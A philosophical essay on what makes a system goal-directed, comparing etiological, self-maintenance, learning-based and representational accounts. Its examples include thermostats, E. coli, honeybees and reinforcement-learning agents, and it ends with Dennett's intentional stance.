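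Markers can also stop an activity. The goal of eating is to supply the body's tissues with nutrients, but these commonly take several hours to arrive. An animal that kept eating until then would eat far too much. Animals' brains rely partly on the stretching of the stomach instead, so an animal stops eating before it has reached the goal. Presumably it would also stop if it filled its stomach with something indigestible.

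Hill and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. Platelets can respond to a good marker on an occasion when there is no injury, or they can respond to a sequence that is a poor guide to injuries in general. A marker is good if responding to it produces clots when and where the body needs them. We cannot judge this from the marker's chemistry alone, because a large chemical difference may be harmless and a small one may be fatal.

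This explains how a system can make a mistake while every molecule in it obeys the laws of chemistry, but not what sets the standard for a mistake. In 1984 Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy used autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own cells, to raise this problem. They argued that Nagel would have to say that the goal of this behaviour is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the immune system goes wrong because it cannot distinguish the markers on the body's cells from those on germs. But they assume that the goal is to destroy infections rather than whatever carries certain markers.

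### What a behaviour is there for

One way to justify that assumption is to look at the past. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), Larry Wright proposed that an animal does something for the sake of an outcome if two conditions hold:

1. The behaviour tends to bring about the outcome.
2. The behaviour occurs because it tends to bring about the outcome.

Philosophers call this an etiological account, because it depends on what caused the behaviour. Immune systems exist because they have destroyed infections, so attacking healthy cells is a mistake. For the bent thermostat, the relevant history is its design. People make thermostats to hold a room at the temperature on the dial, so this one is failing when it holds the room at 26.

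The account also helps identify the goal of Scheffler's cat, which might have been waiting at the mousehole for a mouse, a bird or some cream. Cats crouch quietly in front of holes because doing so helped their ancestors, and perhaps this cat, catch small animals. Crouching at holes has never produced cream, so the cat's history rules out cream as the goal, although it hardly distinguishes a mouse from a young rat.

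Mayr's program view also relies on the past, because natural selection produced the program that guides a process to its end. Critics doubt that the genes contain such a program. A computer program sets out steps in order, whereas DNA mostly specifies molecules, and the cell's state affects which of them the cell makes and when. The physiologist Denis Noble therefore compares the genome to a database that the cell uses.

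Hill and colleagues object to including a program in the definition of goal-directedness. In some bird species the song depends on a genetic program, while in others the young have to learn it. A young male zebra finch practises his father's song thousands of times. Certain neurons in his brain are more active when an attempt comes closer to that song, so he seems to be judging his attempts against a standard he has learned. If goals required an evolved program by definition, we would have settled in advance what biologists need to find out by studying the birds.

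Wright's account does not need a program. A behaviour's results can explain why it occurs by affecting either which genes survive or what an animal learns.

But it implies that a creature without a history has no goals. Suppose the molecules in a swamp came together by chance to form an exact copy of an adult human. This "swampman" would walk to a fridge and eat, but not because eating had ever fed him or any ancestor. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts that the swampman would not immediately be an agent. Others will find this hard to believe, because the swampman would starve if he did not eat.

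### What keeps a system going

Self-maintenance accounts avoid this consequence by finding the standard in how the system is organised now. Unlike a rock, an organism falls apart unless it keeps taking in energy and rebuilding itself. Theorists call such an organisation precarious. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, the liver and lungs depend on the heart to pump blood at a suitable rate, and the heart depends on them. If the heart pumps too slowly, it fails by a standard set by the needs of the rest of the body. The swampman's heart would have to meet the same standard from its first beat.

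Most of what people do is less directly connected with staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama argue that habits also maintain themselves, because repeating an action strengthens the nerves and muscles involved. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, they say, but a web of habits that depend on each other makes up an agent's behavioural identity. The agent's ultimate goal is to maintain that identity, and its other goals are means to this.

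In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a particular kind of glass. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, and the shop does not have his brand, but he finds it at a café. After each failure, he tries another way to reach the same goal. If every way had failed, he would have had to give up the drink and find something else that served a higher goal, such as feeling at ease with his friends. By contrast, a broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same cycle is not directed at a goal, because failing does not change what it does next.

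They apply their account to a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy in one place, A, and the baby finds it there at least three times. The adult then hides the toy in another place, B, while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby still goes to A.

Jean Piaget, who made the A-not-B error famous, explained it by how babies represent hidden objects. But the error also depends on what the baby's body is doing. Babies do better if they stand rather than sit during the B trial, and they are more likely to go wrong after more successes at A. They do not reliably make the mistake if they only have to look for the toy rather than reach for it.

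Barandiaran and Rama follow Esther Thelen and Linda Smith in explaining the mistake as a conflict between the baby's habit of going to A, formed in the earlier trials, and its short-term memory of the toy, which favours B. The baby may even move towards A while looking at B. Moving and looking are both means of getting the toy, and the error is their failure to work together.

This shows that something has gone wrong, but not which part is at fault. According to Barandiaran and Rama, the goal of a bare habit is to repeat itself, and a baby that goes to A has achieved that. We can call going to A a mistake only if we give the toy priority over the habit. The baby's reaction is some reason to do so. Babies look at the people around them more after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy, and experimenters report that some then try B. But an expectation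 seems to be a state that can be correct or incorrect about the toy, so the best evidence that the baby has made a mistake may also be evidence that it represents something.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) define goal-directedness as a bias towards states that help keep the system viable. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all maintain a stable pattern, but on their view only the cell has goals that come from its own organisation. They exclude systems whose goals someone else has assigned and systems that merely settle into equilibrium.

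They also propose disrupting something the system depends on to test whether the system restores it. If we remove the thermostat's metal strip, the room will not produce another, whereas a bacterium makes new receptors throughout its life. They do not claim that having such goals distinguishes every organism from every possible machine.

Bedau's account does not explain why the plant can be better or worse off and the whirlpool cannot. Self-maintenance might explain this, because the plant makes the parts that keep it going. But a whirlpool also helps to sustain itself for a while, by drawing in the water around it. The plant maintains itself in a more elaborate way, but if greater complexity does not give a pendulum a goal, we need a reason to think that more elaborate self-maintenance gives the plant a good of its own and does not just make it last longer.

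Human goals are another difficulty. The enactive approach explains the mind through a living body's activity in its surroundings. In *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, McGann (2007) complained that this approach based goals on biological self-maintenance without defining them in a way that covered social and cultural life. The web of habits is one response, but it works better for the guest with his favourite drink than for someone who wants to abandon her old habits and become a different kind of person.

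### What a machine learns to do

Barandiaran and Rama think a machine's goals usually come from its designer or user. A machine that learns may be different, because its own successes and failures affect what it does. Butlin argues in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2022) that only some kinds of learning can give a system goals.

Butlin begins with Fred Dretske's theory of action. A bird finds that red pellets are good to eat. Its visual system enters a certain state when it sees one, and through learning, that state comes to cause pecking because it is correlated with red pellets. Dretske counts the pecking as an action. Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin admits that a full answer would take more argument, but points out that without the learning requirement, a thermostat would be an agent.

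Butlin thinks Dretske's theory is still too broad. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorted images into 1,000 categories. In training, it received an image, gave a probability for each category, and adjusted itself after receiving the correct label. An internal pattern that occurred with pictures of pandas came to cause the answer "panda" because it occurred with those pictures. This satisfies Dretske's conditions, but Butlin says AlexNet pursues no goal. Like a heart, it has a function but is not an agent.

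AlexNet's answers made no difference to which image it received next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system's actions affect the situations it meets later, and it learns from rewards. In one common method, called Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually lead to. After each action, it moves this estimate part of the way towards a better one, using this error:

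error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (current estimate)

Here γ (gamma) is a number, usually below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that taking a coin in a simple game scores 1 point and ends the round. Picking up a key scores nothing, but the player can then open a door for 10 points. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects half the error each time.

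- In the first round, the system happens to pick up the key. The error is 0, so its estimate for the key stays at 0. It then opens the door. The error is 10, and its estimate for the door rises to 5.
- In the second round, it picks up the key again. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the key rises to 2.25.

The estimate for the coin can never rise above 1. If the system chooses the action with the highest estimate, it will pick up the key, even though the key itself has never scored a point. It picks up the key because of what doing so leads to, much as Wright's account requires, though the history is only two rounds long. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and argues that learning of this kind makes a system an agent. The system remains an agent if its engineers stop it from learning further, because its actions still come from the same history.

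We could record everything this player does and train a second system, in the way AlexNet was trained, to copy it. The two would play identically, but Butlin says that only the first would be an agent. The first learned from how useful the key was, whereas the second learned only to match the recorded moves. It is not obvious that this difference should matter so much, because a bacterium's way of swimming also comes from the successes of others, its ancestors, and on Wright's account it can still have a goal.

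Butlin also argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their predictions during training do not affect the text they receive next. Developers now commonly train such models further by reinforcement learning, so this argument does not rule out agency in the resulting systems.

### Where the answers disagree

*E. coli* makes mistakes too. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that it swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. On the etiological account, this is a mistake because the cell swims as it does only because swimming that way led its ancestors to useful substances. On the self-maintenance account, it is a mistake because the chemical does nothing to keep the cell going. A chance duplicate of the bacterium would have no ancestors but would still need food, so it would have a goal only on the self-maintenance account. Butlin's view also implies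 that the duplicate has no goal, because it has no history of learning or selection. His view is less clear about the ordinary bacterium. He allows that the right kind of selection might give rise to goals, but his definition of an agent requires learning, and the bacterium inherits its way of swimming.

Animals can also harm themselves by mistake. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* finds the bacteria it eats by smell, but some harmful bacteria smell like food, so the worm approaches them and risks infection. Both the etiological and self-maintenance accounts imply that it is looking for food and has made a mistake. Some of these worms learn from experience to avoid the smell. Hill and colleagues use this as evidence against Babcock and McShea's view that a surrounding field directs behaviour, because the worm's response changes while the bacteria and their smell stay the same.

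A worker honeybee can kill herself without making a mistake. When she stings a mammal, her barbed sting usually sticks in its skin and tears out of her body.

| Case | History of selection or design | Self-maintenance | Learning (Butlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a bent strip | It fails to hold the room at 20 | It has no goal of its own | It has no goal |
| *E. coli* swimming towards a useless chemical | It is seeking food and makes a mistake | It is seeking food and makes a mistake | Unclear, since it has not learned to do this |
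| Chance duplicate of *E. coli* swimming towards sugar | It has no goal | It is seeking food | It has no goal |
| Worm approaching harmful bacteria | It is seeking food and makes a mistake | It is seeking food and makes a mistake | Depends on what it has learned |
| Honeybee stinging a mammal | She is defending the nest | Defence is not her own goal, though it may be the colony's | Depends on what she has learned |

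Many of these verdicts are inferences, but the etiological and self-maintenance accounts clearly disagree about the bee. On the etiological account, workers sting because stinging has driven intruders away from nests full of their relatives. The behaviour does not fail when the bee dies. On the self-maintenance account, the sting destroys the organisation that is supposed to give her goals.

One reply is that the goal belongs to the colony. Hill and colleagues suggest something similar about self-sacrifice, and the idea is plausible because a colony can survive the loss of many workers. But the individual worker finds the intruder and changes course when the intruder moves. If defending the nest is only the colony's goal, then an animal can be directed, in the generalised sense, at an outcome that is not its own goal.

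## Does aiming depend on aboutness, or aboutness on aiming?

Several of our hard cases would be easier if systems represented their goals. If something in the cat stands for a mouse, then the cat is waiting for a mouse and not for a bird. If the number in the freezer's control stands for a temperature, the freezer can aim at minus 300 and not at minus 280. One could conclude that a system cannot really aim at an outcome unless something inside it is about that outcome. Some philosophers think the reverse, that nothing could perceive or think about anything unless it already had goals.

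### Okasha's proposal

Okasha doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, which is a group whose members share something that explains how they behave, as all samples of gold share an atomic number. Biologists have quite different explanations for how a tadpole becomes a frog, how an injured salamander regrows a limb and how a salmon finds its stream, and understanding one does not help them understand the others. All three processes reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but this similarity may be superficial.

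If these processes do form a kind, Okasha argues, their inner workings must have something in common. He thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to cause the process. For example, a system might compare a representation of the goal with its actual state, then change that state to reduce the difference. A young zebra finch seems to do this when it practises its father's song. The proposal also covers the woman's journey, because her conscious idea of Lisbon is one sort of representation.

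Other cases fit less well. Okasha accepts that only some goal-directed animal behaviour works by comparison, and *E. coli* can reach sugar without any state that specifies where the sugar is. For the tadpole's growth to qualify, something in its genes would have to represent an adult frog. Some philosophers hold that genes represent the traits they help produce, but this is more controversial than the claim that brain states represent the world. Okasha concludes that if the representations turn out to be missing, we should give up the idea that goal-directed processes form a single kind.

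Even then, the bacterium could still have a goal. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately and use them differently, but they all fly. Similarly, the bacterium and the finch could both tend towards an outcome even if a biologist has to explain each separately.

### What the dial setting stands for

The thermostat looks like the best simple case for the proposal, because it has a part that seems to specify the goal. Suppose turning the dial to 20 degrees moves a metal contact, and the strip closes the switch when it bends far enough to touch the contact. Does the contact's position stand for 20 degrees, or is it only one of the causes of the switching?

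Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, gives a reason to think it is only a cause. His thermostat keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit. We can replace that description with one of the switch, which closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70, with nothing in particular happening at 68. Our thermostat switches at 19.5 and 20.5, and we can predict everything it does from those two figures and the physics of the room, without supposing that any part of it is about 20 degrees.

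This is not conclusive, since we could also describe a brain as cells that fire when other cells fire, without mentioning what its states are about. A more useful question is what we could explain by taking the contact to stand for 20 degrees.

Aboutness might explain error. When someone bent the strip, the thermostat began to hold the room at 26, although the contact had not moved. If the contact still stands for 20, we can say that the thermostat is aiming at 20 and missing. But the only reason to connect that position with 20 is that the manufacturer printed "20" beside it. If the factory had fitted every thermostat with a bent strip, it would have printed "26" there instead. Nothing in the device ties the contact to one number rather than the other, so whatever aboutness the contact has seems to come from people.

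An electronic thermostat is a better candidate. It stores the number 20 and subtracts a sensor's reading from it. Suppose it uses the stored number to control a heater in winter and an air conditioner in summer, and to work out how early to start warming the room for it to reach 20 degrees by 7 a.m. These three processes work differently, and they fit together only because the number corresponds to the same temperature in each. It is then informative to say that the number stands for a temperature, not merely that it has certain effects. One could still object that the number has this role only because engineers gave it that role.

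We can therefore make a better case that one thermostat represents 20 degrees than that the other does. But both keep the room near 20 degrees as the weather changes, and both have that goal in the generalised sense.

### Thoughts that guide a system to its goals

Bennett looks for a similar variety of behaviour in animals before crediting them with thoughts. In his terms, a system has "cognitive teleology" if it does what it thinks will bring about what it wants.

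The thermostat illustrates this pattern because we can say that it "wants" a warmer room and "thinks" that closing the switch will produce one. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and he compared the second state to a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that the machine never does something because it "thinks" that doing so will bring it a nickel, so it does not even illustrate the pattern.

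But Bennett does not believe that the thermostat really has thoughts. He thinks we are justified in explaining behaviour by thoughts and wants only if this groups together actions that no single mechanical rule covers. He calls this the unity condition. An animal that runs, digs, climbs or keeps still to get food, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells, meets the condition. A chameleon might not meet it, because one simple causal link between a fly's position and the tongue's movement might control every strike. If so, Bennett thinks we should stop saying that the chameleon thinks anything about the fly.

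The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still act on its thoughts. Bennett replied that one kind of movement is enough if the creature makes it in response to varied cues that share no simpler feature than being evidence that the movement will get food.

*E. coli* probably fails this test. It has several types of receptor for different substances, but they all feed into the same signal to its filaments, so one rule about that signal covers its runs and tumbles.

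Bennett applies the condition both to thoughts and to "genuine teleology", which implies that neither the bacterium nor the thermostat really has a goal. His argument supports this conclusion about goals less well than the one about thoughts. If a simple mechanism can explain a chameleon's strike, we do not need to mention thoughts, because the thoughts were supposed to explain the same strike. A goal in the generalised sense does not compete with the mechanism in this way, since the mechanism's response to changes in the weather is our reason for saying that the room is directed at 20 degrees.

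Bennett thinks an animal acquires goals and thoughts together, and neither comes first. But a thought has to help guide the animal to something it wants, and other philosophers have tried to derive aboutness from that connection.

### Goals before perception

In *Grounds for Cognition*, Bogdan (1994) argues that organisms process information because they need it to guide themselves to their goals, and that they have goals because their genes program them to maintain and reproduce themselves. He compares this to explaining why skunks smell bad. A chemist can describe the molecules responsible, but to understand why skunks produce them, we need to know that the smell drives attackers away. Likewise, he thinks, we will misunderstand cognition if we treat picturing the world as its basic job and ignore what the picture is for.

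Bogdan describes several forms of guidance. The simplest, which he illustrates with bacteria, suits goals that are nearby and not very specific, and it relies heavily on the laws of nature and a cooperative environment. An animal with a more specific or distant goal has to work out where the goal is from the traces it leaves on the senses. Bogdan calls this guidance semantic because states inside the animal serve as signs of things outside it. More complex animals can combine such signs, and some can also model situations that do not exist yet. These animals can create new goals by forming desires and plans.

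If Bogdan is right, organisms had goals before any of them had states about anything. But this is a claim about why cognition evolved, and something can evolve for a purpose without being defined by it. Feathers may have evolved to keep animals warm, but a feather that warms nothing is still a feather. Saying that genes program an organism's goals is also risky, because if the program specifies an outcome, a critic can reply that the genes represent that outcome and that aboutness was there from the start. Bogdan can avoid this objection if he means only that genes help produce a body that tends to maintain and reproduce itself.

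Mark Okrent, in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, makes the stronger claim that perceiving anything requires a goal. He compares a lion with an iron bar. The bar rusts whenever there is water vapour in the air, so it responds more reliably than the lion, who may or may not react to a buffalo. Yet only the lion perceives what she responds to, and according to Okrent this is because her responses help her to achieve something.

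He also thinks the lion's goal helps determine what her perception is about. When she is hunting, she crouches in the grass if the buffalo is upwind, but may circle round if it is downwind. We say she perceives whether the buffalo is upwind, and not whether it is to the north, because the wind affects whether she will catch it.

Place could not find a case in which a pane of glass was liable to do something under one description but not another. Okrent finds this difference in a lion, who can want a poisonous carcass as meat but not as poison, because eating meat helps keep her alive.

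Okrent holds that plants and wasps act to achieve goals but have no beliefs or desires, because they don't respond flexibly to new conditions or correct their mistakes. He may underestimate wasps, but his argument requires only that some organism fit this description. He also holds that desires depend on goals, writing that "there are no desires without natural ends".

The woman's memory of rain in Lisbon does not refute Okrent, because she has goals. A better counterexample would be a creature that only watches the sky and never does anything as a result. Okrent would have to deny that it sees the clouds, which is hard to accept if we imagine it is conscious. He could fairly ask why the changes that clouds cause inside it are perceptions of clouds, when the rust that vapour causes in iron is not a perception of vapour. Consciousness might be the answer, but we would still need to explain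 how a conscious state comes to be about clouds.

Okrent also requires that most of an agent's actions over time achieve their immediate aims. A lion can meet this requirement even if she loses most of her prey, because she usually succeeds in crouching, turning and running. The machine that always overshoots the light can't meet it, so by this standard it has no goal. Okrent's notion of a goal is therefore narrower than ours, and he still faces the problem of failure.

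### Content from natural selection

Teleosemantics also tries to explain aboutness by what inner states do for an organism. In *The Apparent (Ur-)Intentionality of Living Beings and the Game of Content*, Abramova and Villalobos (2015) summarise it as the view that a representation's content depends on the function for which natural selection favoured it.

When a small, dark, moving thing crosses a frog's field of vision, a state in the frog's visual system makes it flick its tongue. Frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so a defender of teleosemantics can say that it represents a fly. On this view, if the frog snaps at a small dark pellet that an experimenter rolls past, the state has misrepresented the pellet as a fly, whereas smoke cannot misrepresent anything.

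However, selection does not seem to favour one description of the fly over another. Where frogs evolved, the small dark things moving past them were mostly flies, so we can say the state helped frogs catch flies, or food, or small dark things that happened to be nutritious. Each description explains equally well why frogs have the state. But a full account of aboutness has to explain how Ava can believe something of Hesperus and not of Phosphorus, even though both are Venus.

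Teleosemantics also starts from functions, which are not the same as goals. A heart has a function but is not about anything, so the theory has to explain why the state in the frog is about something. The natural answer is that the state guides the frog towards food. If so, aboutness depends on a goal as well as on selection.

The theory can apply to the thermostat if we let design take the place of selection. The contact would then stand for 20 degrees even after someone bent the strip, because engineers put the contact there to keep the room at 20 degrees.

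### Avoiding a circle

If every goal requires a representation and every representation requires a goal, the first organism to have either would need to acquire both at once. That is possible, but it would be hard to explain how one arose from the other.

We can avoid the problem by separating the two senses of "goal". A goal in the strict sense requires aboutness by definition, but the goals that Bogdan and Okrent say aboutness requires are ones that plants and bacteria can have. So a bacterium could be directed at sugar without representing it, a more complex descendant could use signs to find its food, and a still more complex one could desire food and plan how to get it.

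Okasha's proposal is consistent with this if we read it as a claim about which processes form a natural kind. It would contradict this only if he meant that nothing without a representation can be directed at an outcome.

### Directedness without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin try to describe a stage in between, which they call "Ur-intentionality", from the German prefix for something original. A creature at this stage is directed at particular things in its surroundings but doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, so nothing in it is true or false.

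Abramova and Villalobos explain the idea as Hutto developed it with Glenda Satne. On this view, the state in the frog carries information about flies only in the sense that it tends to occur when flies are there. Such information runs in both directions, as it does between a tree's rings and its age. But the frog is directed at the fly, and not the other way around. Hutto and Satne explain this difference by how the whole frog uses the state to get food and by what its ancestors caught. They keep teleosemantics' appeal to the history of selection but drop its claim that this history produces content.

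This form of directedness differs slightly from towardness, because its target is a thing, such as a fly, while a goal is an outcome, such as having eaten the fly. But the two occur together in the frog.

Abramova and Villalobos object that Hutto and Satne have not identified anything unique to living creatures. Nonliving things also commonly respond to some things and not others. Water mixes with wine but not with oil, and a metal bowl reacts with moisture in the air while keeping its shape. A flame even helps sustain itself. If the frog has Ur-intentionality because it responds selectively in ways that preserve it, we need to know why the flame lacks it.

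They follow Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, in arguing that observers ascribe directedness to the frog. A tilted cube falls back onto its base, and a pendulum returns to the centre whichever way we push it. We know that the pendulum is only stable, though a medieval scientist might have said that it seeks the centre.

Living things are stable in a more complicated way, because many of their feedback loops affect each other and some change how others work. When an animal is short of water, one loop keeps changing how its senses and muscles work together until some behaviour brings its water level back to normal. An observer sees the animal get up, walk to the kitchen and drink, and naturally says that it got up in order to drink. Abramova and Villalobos compare this with the way the Sun seems to go round the Earth, an appearance we can explain even though it is not what happens.

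The comparison is a poor one. Learning that the Earth turns shows us that the Sun does not circle it each day, but learning how thirst works does not show us that the animal would have failed to find its bowl if someone had moved it. The animal still tends to reach water from different places, which is all the generalised notion requires. The objection is a bigger problem for Ur-intentionality, because Hutto and Satne need the frog to be directed at flies in some way that goes beyond stability.

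Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, suggests a gradual transition instead. At one end is "weak intentionality", in which processes inside an organism are about conditions it has not yet encountered. At the other end are conceptual mental states, which an animal can use even when the things they are about are absent.

Weak intentionality depends on a regular sequence of events. If one condition usually follows another, an organism may evolve or learn to prepare for the second when it detects the first. Sims cites a 2008 study by Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues, who found that *E. coli* reduces its oxygen-based respiration before oxygen runs low. A cell entering a mammal's gut meets warmth first and a shortage of oxygen later, and the warmth is enough to start the change. A slime mould can anticipate dry conditions that come at regular intervals, and the plant common purslane grows away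 from neighbours that would later shade it.

According to Sims, an organism that does this gives up some of its present stability, for example by using energy, to protect its stability later. He therefore excludes reflexes, which respond only to what is already happening. He also excludes a moon that slows as it approaches the farthest point of its orbit, because it has no condition to maintain. Existing robots do not qualify either, even if they learn to anticipate, because a robot can keep one part at a safe temperature while running out of power. In an organism, a failure in one part often threatens the rest.

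The case for aboutness is stronger here than in the frog, because the anticipation can be wrong. If *E. coli* enters a warm place with plenty of oxygen, it prepares for a shortage that never comes. Its goal is presumably to keep working when oxygen runs low, but the state that prepares it is about the lack of oxygen. An organism can therefore represent something that matters to its goal without representing the goal itself.

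It is also hard to know where weak intentionality begins. Rising sugar is usually followed by more sugar, and *E. coli* responds to the rise by continuing to swim. We could call this response anticipation, or we could say the cell is only reacting to a change that has already happened.

### What a good regulator has to contain

Sims describes organisms as models of the regularities in their environments, and cites a theorem in support. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", any system that maintained an outcome well enough would have to represent something.

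A simplified room illustrates what they proved. Suppose nights are mild or cold with equal probability, and a heater has three settings. The table gives the room's temperature for each combination of night and setting.

| | Heater off | Heater low | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild night | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Cold night | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Conant and Ashby measure success by how little the outcome varies, using a quantity called entropy. If each outcome *z* has probability *p*(*z*), then

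entropy = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

A heater that always runs on low gives 20 degrees on half the nights and 10 on the other half, so the entropy of the temperature is 1 bit. A heater that runs on low on mild nights and high on cold ones always gives 20 degrees, so the entropy is 0.

The proof starts with a regulator that responds to the same conditions in different ways. Suppose that on cold nights a heater is sometimes on low and sometimes on high, which gives different temperatures. Always using the setting that gives the more common temperature would make that temperature even more common and lower the entropy, so the regulator was not the best possible. If both settings give the same temperature, the regulator needs only one of them on those nights. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response to each condition. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model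 because its actions correspond to what the system does.

That is much less than the title suggests. If the room were so well insulated that the low setting gave 20 degrees every night, the best regulator could stay on low all the time. It would still count as a model, although we could learn nothing about the weather from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *General agents contain world models*. Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a good regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose its response, but need not do so internally. He also proposes conditions under which a regulator would actually have to build a model.

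The theorem is even less informative about goals. A heater that is off on mild nights and low on cold ones always gives 10 degrees, so its entropy is also 0. By this measure it is as successful as the heater that always gives 20. Even if we accept that both regulators are models of the weather, we can't tell from the measure of success which temperature either of them was meant to reach.

Conant and Ashby were mainly thinking of regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance. Their example is a cow in a stream of icy air. Nerves in her skin detect the cold, and the temperature in her brain rises without falling first. Our thermostat has to wait for the room to cool, so the room's temperature always varies a little. Like weak intentionality, the cow's response makes representation more plausible because it comes before the change it prevents.

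In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. They show that an observer can still interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as if it had something like a model. But the fact that an observer can interpret an agent this way does not show that a state inside the agent represents anything.

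### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues have a stronger result because they consider agents that can pursue many goals. In one of their examples, someone asks a robot either to repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to favour the option more likely to succeed. Its choice therefore gives us information about how likely each option is to succeed.

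We can work out the probability of a single event by giving an agent the right choices. Suppose the robot has a 70% chance of loosening a bolt on each attempt and can't change that chance. We ask it to press one of two buttons and then make ten attempts. It has to succeed at most k times if it presses red, and more than k times if it presses blue. A perfect agent presses blue when k is 6 or less, because even at k = 6 it has a 65% chance of succeeding more than k times. It presses red when k is 7 or more, because even at k = 7 it has a 62% chance of succeeding at most k times. We can tell from where it switches buttons that its chance of success is about seven in ten.

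The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe them fully.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities governing what happens next do not change.
- The agent always does the same thing given the same history and the same goal.
- Its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for goals that involve up to *n* steps.

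If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can recover an estimate from the agent's choices with an error of no more than

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, if *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. Agents that can handle longer plans must therefore contain more accurate information about their surroundings.

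Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. But the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. For agents that act partly at random, the result requires δ to be below a half. The paper also shows that an agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

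The results do not apply to every system with a goal. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to achieve an outcome immediately after its first action, we cannot recover these probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. A thermostat does not meet the conditions either, because it cannot carry out a series of different tasks.

Even for general agents, the theorem shows only that we can recover the probabilities from what the agent would do. Richens and colleagues say it does not show how the agent uses this information, or whether it plans with it. An enormous table that listed the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. We could recover the bolt's chance of success from that table, although no single entry would stand for it.

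### A model of the world and a representation of the goal

A model of the world also does not determine the goal. The woman's railway timetable would be just as useful to someone going to Porto. The robot's information about the bolt is the same whether its goal is to loosen or tighten it. Richens and colleagues give the agent its goal and use its choices to learn about the environment. Other methods infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but they need a model of the environment to start with.

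There is still some reason to expect a general agent to represent its goals. If it can pursue either of two goals in the same surroundings and with the same history, something must determine which one it pursues. In these agents, that is the goal someone gives them as input. If that input leads to different actions in different situations, all directed at the same outcome, we can argue that it is a representation, as we did for the number in the electronic thermostat. The argument is stronger here because the range of actions is much wider.

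A system with only one goal does not need anything to tell that goal apart from others. We could make a thermostat without a dial by fixing its contact at the factory. It would hold the room near 20 degrees as well as one with a dial, but no part of it would have the job of specifying 20 degrees instead of some other temperature.

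## Are the goals in the system or in the eye of the observer?

If no part of a thermostat has the job of specifying 20 degrees, we might suspect that its goal exists only in our description of it. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance may seem to support this view, since it treats goals as something we attribute to a system in order to predict it, but Dennett did not conclude that goals exist only in our descriptions.

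### Prediction and real patterns

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at. On the second, it is like having style, where the answer depends partly on who is asking. He thinks each view is partly right, because beliefs are objective but we can detect them only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and seeing how well it works.

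He describes three such strategies. We could predict when an alarm clock will ring by calculating how its parts move, which he calls taking the physical stance. It is easier to take the design stance, where we assume the clock will work as designed and check the alarm time set on its dial. Taking the intentional stance means working out what a rational agent in the thing's situation would believe and want, and predicting that the thing will act on those beliefs and desires.

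This strategy works on people almost all the time, and at least a little on clams and thermostats. An electrician told Dennett that he protected a water pump by supposing that lightning wants the best way to the ground. The strategy even seems to work on a lectern. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we will correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

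An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior without mentioning goals, and a clever enough being could predict ours in the same way. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Dennett replies that they will have missed something unless they notice that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with much the same effect on the market.

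The same is true of our heated room. A Martian could calculate the path of every air molecule without noticing that the room ends up near 20 degrees on cold nights, on mild nights and with the windows open. This happens whether or not anyone notices it. Dennett says that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that the facts about whether it succeeds are "perfectly objective".

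On his view, a system really has a goal if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as having that goal, and we did not simply choose the goal to fit what we already knew. No deeper fact could show that the system was only behaving as if it had the goal.

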